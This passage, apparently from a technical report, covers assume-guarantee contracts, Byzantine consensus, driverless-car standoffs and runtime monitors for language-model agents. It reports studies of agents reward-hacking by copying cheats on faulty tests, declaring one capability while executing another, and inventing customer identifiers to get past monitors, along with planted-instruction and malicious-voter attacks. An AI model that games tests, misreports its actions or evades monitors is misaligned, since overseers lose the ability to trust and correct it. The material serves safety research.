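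The result is another conditional specification. The assumption is that at most $t$ of the $n$ agents are malicious, and the guarantee is that the honest ones will all reach the same decision. In a network that can delay messages for an unknown time, this is possible only if

$$n \ge 3t+1,$$

so fewer than a third of the agents may be malicious.

The smallest example has four agents, one of whom may be malicious. Suppose that A, B, C and D must decide whether to approve a payment, and a decision needs three matching votes. Requiring all four would let one attacker block every decision by staying silent. Any two groups of three must have at least

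$$3+3-4=2$$

members in common. At most one of those two is malicious, so at least one is honest, and honest agents vote only once. "Yes" and "no" therefore can't both get three votes.

Three agents wouldn't be enough to tolerate one attacker. The attacker might stay silent, so the agents would have to accept two votes as a decision. But two groups of two might share only one member, and if that member were the attacker, it could vote differently in each group and cause two conflicting decisions.

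### Proof of guilt

Now suppose C and D are both malicious, which breaks the assumption. They send "yes" votes to A and "no" votes to B. A sees three votes for "yes", from A, C and D, and approves the payment. B sees three votes for "no", from B, C and D, and rejects it.

The agreement has failed, but if the votes carry digital signatures, A and B can compare them and find that C and D each signed both answers. Anyone can check this evidence. It can't incriminate A or B, because each of them signed only one answer.

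In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this for PBFT, a well-known agreement protocol. Suppose a group has $3t+1$ members, of whom at most $2t$ are malicious. If two honest members reach conflicting decisions, the signed messages prove the guilt of at least $t+1$ members, more than a third of the group. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) calls such evidence a "certificate of guilt".

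The proof is harder when the conflicting decisions come from different rounds of voting. If "yes" wins in one round, its supporters must report this to the leader of the next round, so that the group won't switch to "no". Malicious supporters can hide their earlier votes. To expose them, an investigator compares the signatures on the first decision with those on the later reports. The investigator needs only one honest member's record of those reports.

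This gives the group some protection beyond its original assumption. With up to $t$ malicious members, the honest ones can't disagree. With $t+1$ to $2t$, they might, but they can then prove who caused the disagreement. The proof doesn't undo the payment, so it deters attackers only if they have something to lose, such as a deposit or their place in the group.

The method also requires signed messages and a known membership, with each signature tied to one member. Sheng and colleagues show that a version of PBFT whose votes lack digital signatures can't prove anyone's guilt, because malicious members can forge a record of the votes they received. Without a known membership, an attacker could join under many names and easily exceed the limit of one third.

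Small details of the protocol also affect how many guilty members can be identified. Sheng and colleagues compared three versions of another protocol, HotStuff, that are equally good at preventing disagreement. Two of them can prove the guilt of $t+1$ members, but the third can identify only one because its votes don't record which earlier decision they were based on.

These proofs apply only when honest members reach conflicting decisions. A member who blocks a decision by staying silent leaves no signed evidence of fault, and may just have a slow connection.

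### Tests with language-model agents

A protocol guarantees agreement only if the honest agents follow it, and language-model agents may not do so reliably. In Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer's *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), each agent in a group of 4 to 16 started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of those numbers. No agent had a preference about which number won. Even with no attackers, only 41.6% of the 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of its runs, but in only 59.1% when its instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present. When Berdoz and colleagues added real attackers, the groups mostly ran out of time instead of agreeing on a bad number.

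Ordinary software can help agents agree when some of them are hostile. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a similar game with 15 honest agents and added a classical filter, which removes the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. With two or four attackers, well under a third of the group, the agents agreed in 0% to 80% of runs without the filter, depending on the settings, and in 90% to 100% with it. This was a fairly easy test for the filter because the attackers proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Both studies used small models, so current ones may do better.

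Some groups can't succeed if even one member is hostile. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a game in which each earns 10 points only if all four cooperate. Otherwise, an agent that defects gets 3 points and one that cooperates gets nothing. One agent always promised to cooperate and then defected, so the group could never earn the 10 points. The others noticed after the first round, and their cooperation fell from 98% to 43%. Llama and Qwen agents mostly kept cooperating and earned 0.45 points a round, while DeepSeek and Mixtral agents mostly defected and earned 2.42.

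Other researchers have adapted the voting rules to language models. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes a scheme that gives more confident agents more weight, and reports consensus with up to six malicious agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, point out that this scheme relies on malicious agents to report their confidence honestly. Byzantine fault tolerance is supposed to avoid such assumptions about how attackers behave. They tested the scheme on 30 commonsense questions with seven agents, one of which was an attacker that always claimed to be completely certain. The agents' accuracy fell from 69.0% before they conferred to 14.3% afterward. When each agent instead scored the others' answers for itself, accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

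Signed votes can also certify a bad decision. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ten agents, two of them malicious, judge whether evidence supports a claim. A verdict needs five signatures. On one claim, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. The two attackers sided with the three, and the system's tie-breaking rule turned the 5–5 tie into a certified verdict of "supported". Refusing to certify ties fixed this, and reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision from 90% to 88%. The underlying weakness is that two groups of five agents can have no members in common. A verdict would need seven signatures to ensure that any two groups of signers share an honest member, as in the four-agent example.

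The attackers could also vote with the honest majority but give reasons that the evidence didn't support. In a pilot with ten claims, the system certified their bad reasoning every time. The signatures show who endorsed a verdict, but someone still has to check the argument behind it.

The limit on the number of attackers may be unrealistic for language-model agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical protocols assume a fixed number of malicious agents, whereas a malicious message can spread from one language-model agent to the next. A group that starts with one compromised agent in ten could soon have more than three, especially if all ten are copies of the same model and are vulnerable to the same message.

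## What changes when the other agents are also AI systems?

Developers can build machines to follow a common rule, which nobody can do with human drivers. In the "utopia" result of RSS, no cars collide if all of them comply with its rules. If every car on a road were driverless, the makers could in principle meet that condition by agreeing on one set of limits and writing it into all their software.

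### Matching assumptions to guarantees

The result needs every assumption about another agent to follow from something that agent guarantees. If agent $i$ makes the assumption $A_i$ about agent $j$, and $j$ gives the guarantee $G_j$, then

$$G_j \Rightarrow A_i$$

must be true for every pair of agents that can affect each other. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set a similar condition for language-model agents that hand work to one another. Suppose that one agent guarantees only that a refund request contains an amount, while the next assumes that the amount is within company policy. Each can then do its job as specified and the company can still pay a refund that breaks its policy.

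Cars from different makers can have the same mismatch. Suppose maker A's cars never brake harder than 8 m/s² and assume that other cars won't either, while maker B's cars may brake at up to 10 m/s² and assume the same of others. A car from B can safely follow a car from A, because it leaves more room than it needs. But a car from A that follows one from B at 30 m/s can have 11.25 m less room than it needs to stop, as in the earlier crash.

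This time neither car broke its maker's specification. B's car braked within its own limit, and A's car relied on a false assumption. Under RSS with a single shared bound, an investigator could name someone who broke the rules, but with two bounds the cars can crash even though both satisfy their conditional specifications.

Maker A could fix this by assuming 10 m/s² and following at a greater distance, or maker B could limit its cars to 8 m/s². Either way, the makers have to know each other's numbers. Three makers need six comparisons, because each must check its assumption against the other two makers' limits, and ten makers need ninety. The IEEE standard doesn't set a common number. If a regulator set one, each maker would only have to check its own cars against it.

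### Promises that depend on each other

Even if all the assumptions match, the argument for safety looks circular. Car 1 keeps its guarantee if car 2 does, and car 2 keeps its guarantee if car 1 does:

$$G_2 \Rightarrow G_1 \quad\text{and}\quad G_1 \Rightarrow G_2$$

Suppose each of two cars will keep its guarantee if the other does. Both statements are true if both cars keep their guarantees, but also if neither does. Similarly, two neighbors who each promise to clear the snow if the other clears it can both leave it all winter without breaking their promises.

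The solution is to make each promise depend only on the past. Each neighbor could promise to clear the snow every day as long as the other has cleared it on all previous days. On the first day there are no previous days, so both must clear it. On the second day both have a clean record, so both must clear it again, and so on. In general, the argument needs

$$G_2 \text{ at steps } 0,\dots,n-1 \;\Rightarrow\; G_1 \text{ at step } n,$$

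and the same with the two agents swapped. RSS works like this. The cars start a safe distance apart, and each driver's duties depend on what the other car has already done, with a response time in which to react.

This doesn't work for promises to do something eventually, because there is no definite moment at which an agent breaks them. Suppose two cars meet in a street too narrow for them to pass, and each has promised to go ahead once the other has reversed out of the way. They can wait forever without either breaking its promise. They also comply with RSS, which guarantees that cars won't collide but not that they will get anywhere.

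### Standoffs between driverless cars

Many of the publicly reported incidents between driverless cars from 2024 to 2026 were standoffs of this kind. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes two from 2024. In April, six Waymo cars blocked a highway on-ramp in San Francisco. In November, two Waymo cars were stuck behind a delivery van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped while trying to pass the van, and a fourth was behind it. An expert told the outlet that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when the cars meet in a tight space.

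In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a standoff between cars from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla. The cars met on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, according to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla tried to reverse out of its way, but that repeated attempts failed to clear the street. According to the report, the companies' cars can't communicate with each other, whereas human drivers would settle the matter with a look or a gesture.

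About a week later, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported another case there. A Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane, leaving a Tesla stuck between it and a second Waymo.

A shared rule about who reverses, such as requiring the car nearer to a gap to back up, would end many standoffs. Tossing a coin would also work. If two identical cars each toss a coin to decide whether to reverse, exactly one reverses in half of all attempts, so they need two attempts on average. But both makers would have to adopt the rule, and a third car can block the way out.

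Actual contact between driverless cars seems to be rarer and mostly minor. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three Waymos blocked a dead-end street on December 6, 2025. Waymo said in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* that two of them had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. Nobody was in them. The cars all came from one company, so there were no differences between makers' numbers to reconcile. But the collision-free result covers only cars that follow the rules, and having the same maker doesn't ensure that they do.

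A much worse crash followed in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, but neither of the two driverless Waymos involved caused it. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that an oncoming vehicle hit one stationary Waymo at speed and pushed it into the other. Three people went to the hospital, one with life-threatening injuries.

The official record of incidents between driverless cars has gaps. In notes on its crash data, Waymo (2025) mentions one federal report involving two Waymos, one of them parked. Since June 2025, a company no longer has to report damage of $1,000 or less if another vehicle struck its car. It must still report the contact if its own car struck the other vehicle, so a light collision between two driverless cars should appear at least once. A standoff without contact doesn't count as a crash.

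### Bounds measured on people

Bounds on behavior that are based on human driving may not hold for driverless cars. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but these cars now also meet other driverless cars, which are erratic in a different way. A car that assumes others react as slowly as people may leave more room than it needs, and one that expects a stopped driver to wave it through soon could wait a long time.

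Machines can also change much faster than people do. The habits of a city's drivers shift over years, so a drone recording from last spring still describes them fairly well. An expert told KTVU that once engineers have patched a driverless fleet's software, they can immediately update every vehicle. This helps when the patch fixes a dangerous mistake, but it can also make everyone else's measurements of the fleet out of date.

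Makers could avoid this problem by promising limits on how their vehicles behave, instead of leaving other makers to measure how the vehicles usually behave. If a simple layer of software, like the backup controller in Hasuo's design, enforced the braking limit and stayed the same through updates, other makers could rely on that limit no matter how much the rest of the software changed.

Machines with the same software can also all go wrong at the same moment. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that many Waymos stopped at the dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections, and that the company suspended its service. Suppose each driver has a one in a thousand chance of stopping in the middle of an intersection in an outage. The chance that two given drivers both stop would be one in a million if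 their mistakes were independent, but could be nearly one in a thousand if both were copies of the same software.

### Copies of a model fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much failures overlap between language-model agents. In their main experiment, two agents worked on each of 18,000 simulated missions in retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent passed its work to the second, and ordinary software rather than a language model checked whether each agent had kept to its contract.

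The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral. The second agent used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma in the rest. The first agent failed in 38% to 39% of missions whichever model the second agent used.

| Second agent | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both failed, if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
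|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

The overlap is the share of missions where both agents failed, out of those where at least one did. It was 90.0% for two copies of one model. The second copy failed in 92% of the missions where the first failed and 1.4% of those where the first succeeded. The odds ratio compares the second copy's odds of failing in these two cases.

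Using a different model reduced both measures, but choosing one from a different company did not consistently reduce them further. The overlap with the other company's model was higher than with the smaller Mistral model, but only because the Mistral model was weaker and often failed alone. The odds ratio, which accounts for such differences in failure rates, fell from 131 to 107, but this drop was not statistically significant.

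Some of the overlap could arise because the first agent passed bad work to the second. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran a three-agent version in which two copies of Mistral Small never saw each other's output, and their overlap was still 83% to 85%. The replacement models differed in ability as well as in identity, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. It also included only one replacement from each company, which is too few to show that the company never matters.

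These results matter most when one agent checks another. Suppose each fails 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. With an overlap of 90%, the chance $x$ that both fail satisfies

$$\frac{x}{0.1+0.1-x}=0.9,$$

which gives $x\approx 9.5\%$. The checker would catch only about one in twenty of the other agent's failures.

The 90% figure may not apply to agents that fail this rarely, because the overlap depends on how often each agent fails. If the odds ratio stays the same instead, the joint failure rate is 9.0% for two copies and about 7.5% for models from different companies, both still far above 1%. In a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the failure rates were 1.7% and 5.9%, and the overlap fell to 29%. But there were still 33 joint failures in the 1,901 missions, compared with about 2 expected if the agents failed independently.

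Shared failures can also help when a task needs both agents to succeed, because failures on the same missions leave more missions where both succeed. The two copies of Mistral Small both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, whereas 38.1% would be expected if their failures were independent. Multiplying the agents' separate success rates therefore underestimates the success rate when both must succeed, and overestimates it when one is a backup for the other.

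On the road, one driver can often prevent a crash by compensating for another's mistake. The earlier crash required two mistakes: the front driver braked too hard, and the rear driver responded too weakly. If one car in 100 makes the first mistake and one in five makes the second, a crash happens one time in 500 when the mistakes are independent. If the same glare or software fault causes both, the crash rate could be one in 100, even though each car's own error rate is unchanged.

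### Cheating spreads

Agents can also fail together because they influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds, such as code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was wrong.

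Agents in teams could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. The next table combines results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

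Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors without any marks. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

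The habit of cheating partly carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then solved a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

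The copying has two plausible explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. When single agents had no cheat to copy and saw only a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents may also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too.

The models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

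Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which misconduct seems to have spread through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so reading it may have reinforced their tendency to cheat more than it created one.

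If cheating does spread this easily, a rate measured on single agents says little about a group. Take a group of ten agents that works properly as long as no more than three of them cheat. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, more than three will cheat in about 0.4% of rounds. But the chance that at least one cheats is

$$1-0.93^{10}\approx 52\%.$$

If the system accepts that cheat and shows it to the others, nearly all of them may cheat in the next round. The assumption that seemed safe 99.6% of the time could then fail about half the time.

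Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early on. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no mark on it, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that the record is less likely to show a successful cheat.

### A guarantee without independence

A developer needs to know how often the members of a group fail together before making a promise about the whole group. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that gives a lower limit, at a stated confidence level, on how often all the agents succeed. The certificate requires no assumption about how one agent's failures relate to another's.

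One of their examples shows how it works. Three agents each succeed on 60% of missions. If their failures were independent, all three would succeed on 21.6%. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Now suppose the developer runs the agents on the same missions and finds that each pair succeeds together on about 46.5%. Of the 60% of missions on which agent 1 succeeds, agent 2 then fails on 13.5% of all missions, and so does agent 3. In the worst case, these are different missions, so all three agents succeed on at least

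$$60\%-13.5\%-13.5\%=33\%.$$

With more agents, a computer does the same calculation by linear programming, a standard way to find the smallest or largest value that a set of constraints allows. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities to those combinations that fit the measurements, the program finds the one in which all four agents succeed least often. Because the measurements come from a limited number of missions, the program uses a range for each one instead of an exact figure. The ranges are wide enough that all the true values lie inside them with 95% confidence.

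Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The certificate guaranteed only 24.6% based on the success rates of single agents and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2% without any new missions.

Filling in the missing information with a standard statistical model of how failures overlap can give the wrong answer. In the three-agent example, such a model estimates that all three succeed on 39.2% of missions, although 33% fits the same measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which 33% was the true rate. The model's lower limits were supposed to be correct 95% of the time, but they were correct in only 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty range around the wrong estimate. The certificate was correct in every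 trial.

The certificate applies only to the same kinds of missions, arrangement of agents and model versions, so a model upgrade voids it. The calculation also doubles in size with every extra agent, and fifty agents would have over a quadrillion combinations.

It also assumes that missions don't affect each other. That would be false for agents like Vaid's, which cheated more on a second problem after seeing a cheat on the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this assumption in another certificate by tracking the whole group's results as they arrive. They treat each mission as a bet that the group succeeds more often than some threshold, and issue the certificate once the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. If the group's chance of success never exceeds the threshold, they issue it at most 5% of the time.

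However, this certificate is permanent once issued. In one test it stayed valid through 340 failures in a row, because it records that the group was once reliable enough. An operator who updates a model would have to start the count again.

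## How can fault conditions be written for language-model agents?

A fault condition for a language-model agent needs the same parts as one for a car: an assumption, a guarantee and a way to tell from a record whether the agent kept the guarantee. But RSS relies on several features of driving that these agents mostly lack.

A driver needs to know little about another car beyond its position and speed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the state of a language-model agent includes its conversation, the tools it has used and the meaning of the text. The agent's randomness comes from how the model picks each piece of text, and engineers understand it less well than sensor noise.

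Physics also limits how quickly a driver's situation can get worse. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s takes nearly four seconds to stop, which gives the driver behind time to react. An agent, however, can empty a bank account with one tool call. Drivers can nearly always reduce the harm by braking, but an agent that stops after canceling a customer's flight and before booking the new one leaves the customer stranded. Drivers on the same road also share one set of traffic rules, while two companies' agents may have no rules in common.

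### A substitute for each part of RSS

Designers can build substitutes for most of these features. In the table, "published" means that someone has described a system with the substitute, and "suggestion" marks an idea that follows from the comparison with driving.

| Part of RSS | Substitute for language-model agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and speeds | A record of tool calls, their results and running totals | Published |
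| Limits on acceleration and braking | Limits on spending, permissions and the number of calls | Published |
| Response time | A number of steps within which the agent must correct a minor breach | Published |
| Safe distance | A reserve that covers the worst others can do before the agent responds | Suggestion |
| Time to react to others | A delay before an irreversible action takes effect | Suggestion |
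| Braking | Refusing to act, or stopping to ask a person | Published |
| Evasive maneuver | A safer action to take when a monitor blocks the planned one | Published |
| Shared traffic rules | Common message formats and contracts | Published |

Spending limits are the closest match to a braking bound, because software can enforce them exactly. Bhardwaj treats both spending limits and bans on particular tools as hard limits. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) adds limits on time and computing resources, and requires that the budgets an agent gives its helpers fit within its own budget.

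With such limits, a designer could calculate something like a safe distance. Suppose an agent must keep a shared account from going into the red. Three other agents can also pay from it, each at most $50 at a time and at most twice in any two minutes. If the agent needs two minutes to freeze the account, it must start as soon as the balance falls below

$$3 \times 2 \times \$50 = \$300.$$

No balance would be large enough without a limit on how often the others can pay. This limit takes the place of physical constraints, but it reduces permissiveness because the last $300 is unavailable for normal use.

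Delaying irreversible actions would also give others time to react. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. An agent's payments could similarly wait for an hour, though a delay would be useless for work that has to happen immediately.

The usual substitute for braking is to stop and ask. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract lists a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining the task with an explanation or passing it to a person. The contract needs to limit how often an agent can ask, or the agent could comply by asking about everything, much as a car could avoid fault by staying parked. Stopping can also be technically difficult. *Agent Contracts* notes that halting a model partway through a run would require support from its provider, and leaves rules on human approval to future work.

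Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested rules similar to shared traffic rules on teams of agents that write software. Each agent had a contract listing what it must receive and what it must produce. Messages had a fixed format, and a team could move to the next stage only after a check. On short programming problems, failures fell from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On larger programs, GPT-4.1 nano's failures fell only from 103 to 90. A language model counted the failures. Mao and colleagues made all the changes at once, so the contracts may account for only part of the drop.

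Someone also has to check that agents follow shared rules. Under Agent2Agent, the open protocol that Mao and colleagues built on, each agent publishes a card declaring what it can do. The software company Red Hat warns in *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) that an agent can declare one capability and execute another without anything in the chain of delegation detecting it. Red Hat's tool looks for such mismatches by testing agents and analyzing records of their runs.

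### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* introduced ContrAgent in September 2026. This system applies assume-guarantee contracts to the record of an agent's tool calls. It intercepts each call and checks it before the tool runs. The check does not use a language model, so the same record always produces the same verdict.

The assumption in each contract covers what the agent doesn't control, such as tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. The guarantee covers the agent's own conduct. In the paper's main example, an agent that handles refunds must get approval before it pays one, and no refund may exceed $42. Writing $\mathsf{U}$ for "until" and $\mathsf{G}$ for "always", this guarantee amounts to

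$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{approval})\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to \text{amount} \le 42).$$

Suppose the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund. Nothing it did later could repair this breach, so ContrAgent blocks the call before any money is refunded.

A refund contract could also assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorization data. At each step, the contract then has one of three verdicts:

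| Verdict | Example | What ContrAgent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption failed | The policy service returns invalid data | Withhold the data from the agent |
| Guarantee violated | The agent proposes a $50 refund | Block the call |
| Still open | The agent is waiting for approval and has paid nothing | Let the agent continue |

Under the plain form $A \Rightarrow G$, invalid data from the policy service would free the agent to refund any amount. ContrAgent closes this loophole by blocking an event that would permanently break either the assumption or the guarantee. However, it can't undo what a tool has already done, such as sending a payment, even if it withholds the result from the agent.

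Each contract also specifies what happens when ContrAgent blocks a call. ContrAgent can refuse the call, redirect the agent to a safer one or pass the decision to a person. The agent receives an explanation, for example that it must check the policy first, and can try again.

ContrAgent can also handle promises to do something eventually. A duty to confirm each refund stays open until the agent's session is about to end. ContrAgent then reminds the agent, and records a violation if the session ends without a confirmation.

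ContrAgent's final verdict on a finished record is more lenient. It excuses the agent if an assumption failed at any point, even after the agent had broken its guarantee. For example, an agent that broke its guarantee by paying out $50 at noon would be excused if the policy service sent invalid data at one o'clock. An investigator would need the step-by-step verdicts, which a replay also computes, to find the earlier breach.

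The refund rule has a gap too, since an agent with approval could pay $42 twice. ContrAgent can count calls, so a designer who anticipates this problem could limit the agent to one refund per session.

### How well it worked

The tests used four benchmarks, one with live agents and three with recorded runs.

| Benchmark | Comparison | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| SOPBench, customer service (live) | Without guardrails, agents completed 91% of permitted tasks and avoided 32% of forbidden ones | 90% and 98% |
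| AgentDojo, planted instructions | 18.0% of attacks succeeded | 5.3% |
| R-Judge, 571 records of safe and unsafe behavior | GPT-4o scored 74.4% at identifying unsafe records | 91.8% |
| τ²-bench, customer service | Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain | Found that none of these tasks was free of breaches in all four |

SOPBench is the best test of enforcement because the agents could respond when ContrAgent blocked them. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions raised its safety score to 94%, but it completed only 64% of permitted tasks. When a second language model judged every call, safety was 98% but completion was only 24%. With a weaker model, the safety score was only 45% with written instructions but still 98% with ContrAgent.

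However, on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same contracts detected only about 75% of the unsafe runs. They missed the rest mostly because no contract covered the failure.

The zero on τ²-bench overstates how badly Claude did, because nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed without a breach in all four attempts rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

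### Limits that hold with a certain probability

A payment tool can refuse to send $50, but it is harder for software to detect that a reply reveals personal information or has an unprofessional tone. Bhardwaj's contracts therefore don't require perfect compliance. They separate hard limits, which the agent must never break, from soft limits, which it may break briefly. An agent satisfies a contract if two statements are true of its sessions:

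- With probability at least $p$, it keeps every hard limit at every step.
- With probability at least $p$, whenever it is breaking more than a fraction $\delta$ of the soft limits, it gets back to $\delta$ or less within $k$ steps.

The recovery window $k$ resembles the response time in RSS. It can make a large difference over a long session. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets through 100 steps without a breach is

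$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If it also recovers from 95% of breaches in time, the chance that it has no unrepaired breach is at least

$$1 - 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 95\%.$$

This helps only with breaches that the agent can repair. It can apologize for a rude reply, but it can't undo telling a stranger a customer's address. The steps of a real session are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may break the same rule repeatedly.

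The probability makes it difficult to assign fault for breaking a hard limit. With $p = 0.99$, an operator who runs 10,000 sessions a day should expect up to 100 sessions in which a hard limit is broken, even if the agent satisfies its contract. A single breach then doesn't show that the agent violated the contract, and an investigator needs statistics from many sessions. This is close to the promise that harm will be rare, which RSS was supposed to replace. A limit that software can enforce exactly, such as a spending limit, should not need a probability.

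Bhardwaj reports 88% to 100% compliance with hard limits in tests on seven models over 1,980 sessions. The low end is below the 99% he recommends where safety is critical. The contracts' assumptions also cover only the start of a session, so they place no bounds on what other agents do later.

### Plans checked in advance

Blocking a bad action can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. In the system, released in November 2026, a language model writes the plan as a set of steps and branches. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every tool call will have valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy.

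In one example, a customer wants to cancel an airline reservation. The policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first check that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. The model's first plan is to look up the reservation, check the time and cancel. Dafny finds that this plan omits the flight check, so the model has to revise it.

These proofs assume that each tool follows its contract. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. During the run, a monitor checks every call and result, in case the agent departs from its plan or a tool breaks its contract. If the agent's call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and the agent looks for another route in the plan. If a tool breaks its contract, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof no longer applies. Aborting is safer than continuing with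 a false assumption, but it could still leave the customer with a canceled reservation and no refund.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | No guardrail | Bhardwaj's contracts | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 29.8% | 90.4% |
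| Toolathlon (long tasks with files and documents) | 11.6% | 4.7% | 18.6% |

No model broke any rule with Soteria, but the completion rates are better evidence that the method works, because the monitor blocks whatever breaks the rules and He and colleagues counted breaches using the same rules. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. When they checked plans without using the monitor, a smaller model's breaches on the airline tasks fell only from 13 to 10, so agents still need supervision while they carry out a verified plan.

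*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires a proof for the agent's tool calls. Its main theorem is that the contract holds at every instant until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The theorem depends on stated assumptions, including a model of what each operation can do to the system. A designer can make such assumptions easier to justify by restricting the agent's access.

### Mistakes in the rules

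A proof is useful only if the formal rules mean what their writers intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a test in which GPT-4o translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. The output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, but a wrong rule is dangerous because the verifier can approve an unsafe plan without warning. People reviewed the rules for both ContrAgent and Soteria. For Soteria, this took a few hours per benchmark.

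Enforcing correct rules can also prevent an agent from completing its tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax". When the monitor blocked the agents, they made up customer identifiers to get past the checks. The study used two fairly small models. ContrAgent's 90% completion rate on SOPBench suggests that the loss can be much smaller when agents get clear explanations and the rules block only what they should.

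### Several agents together

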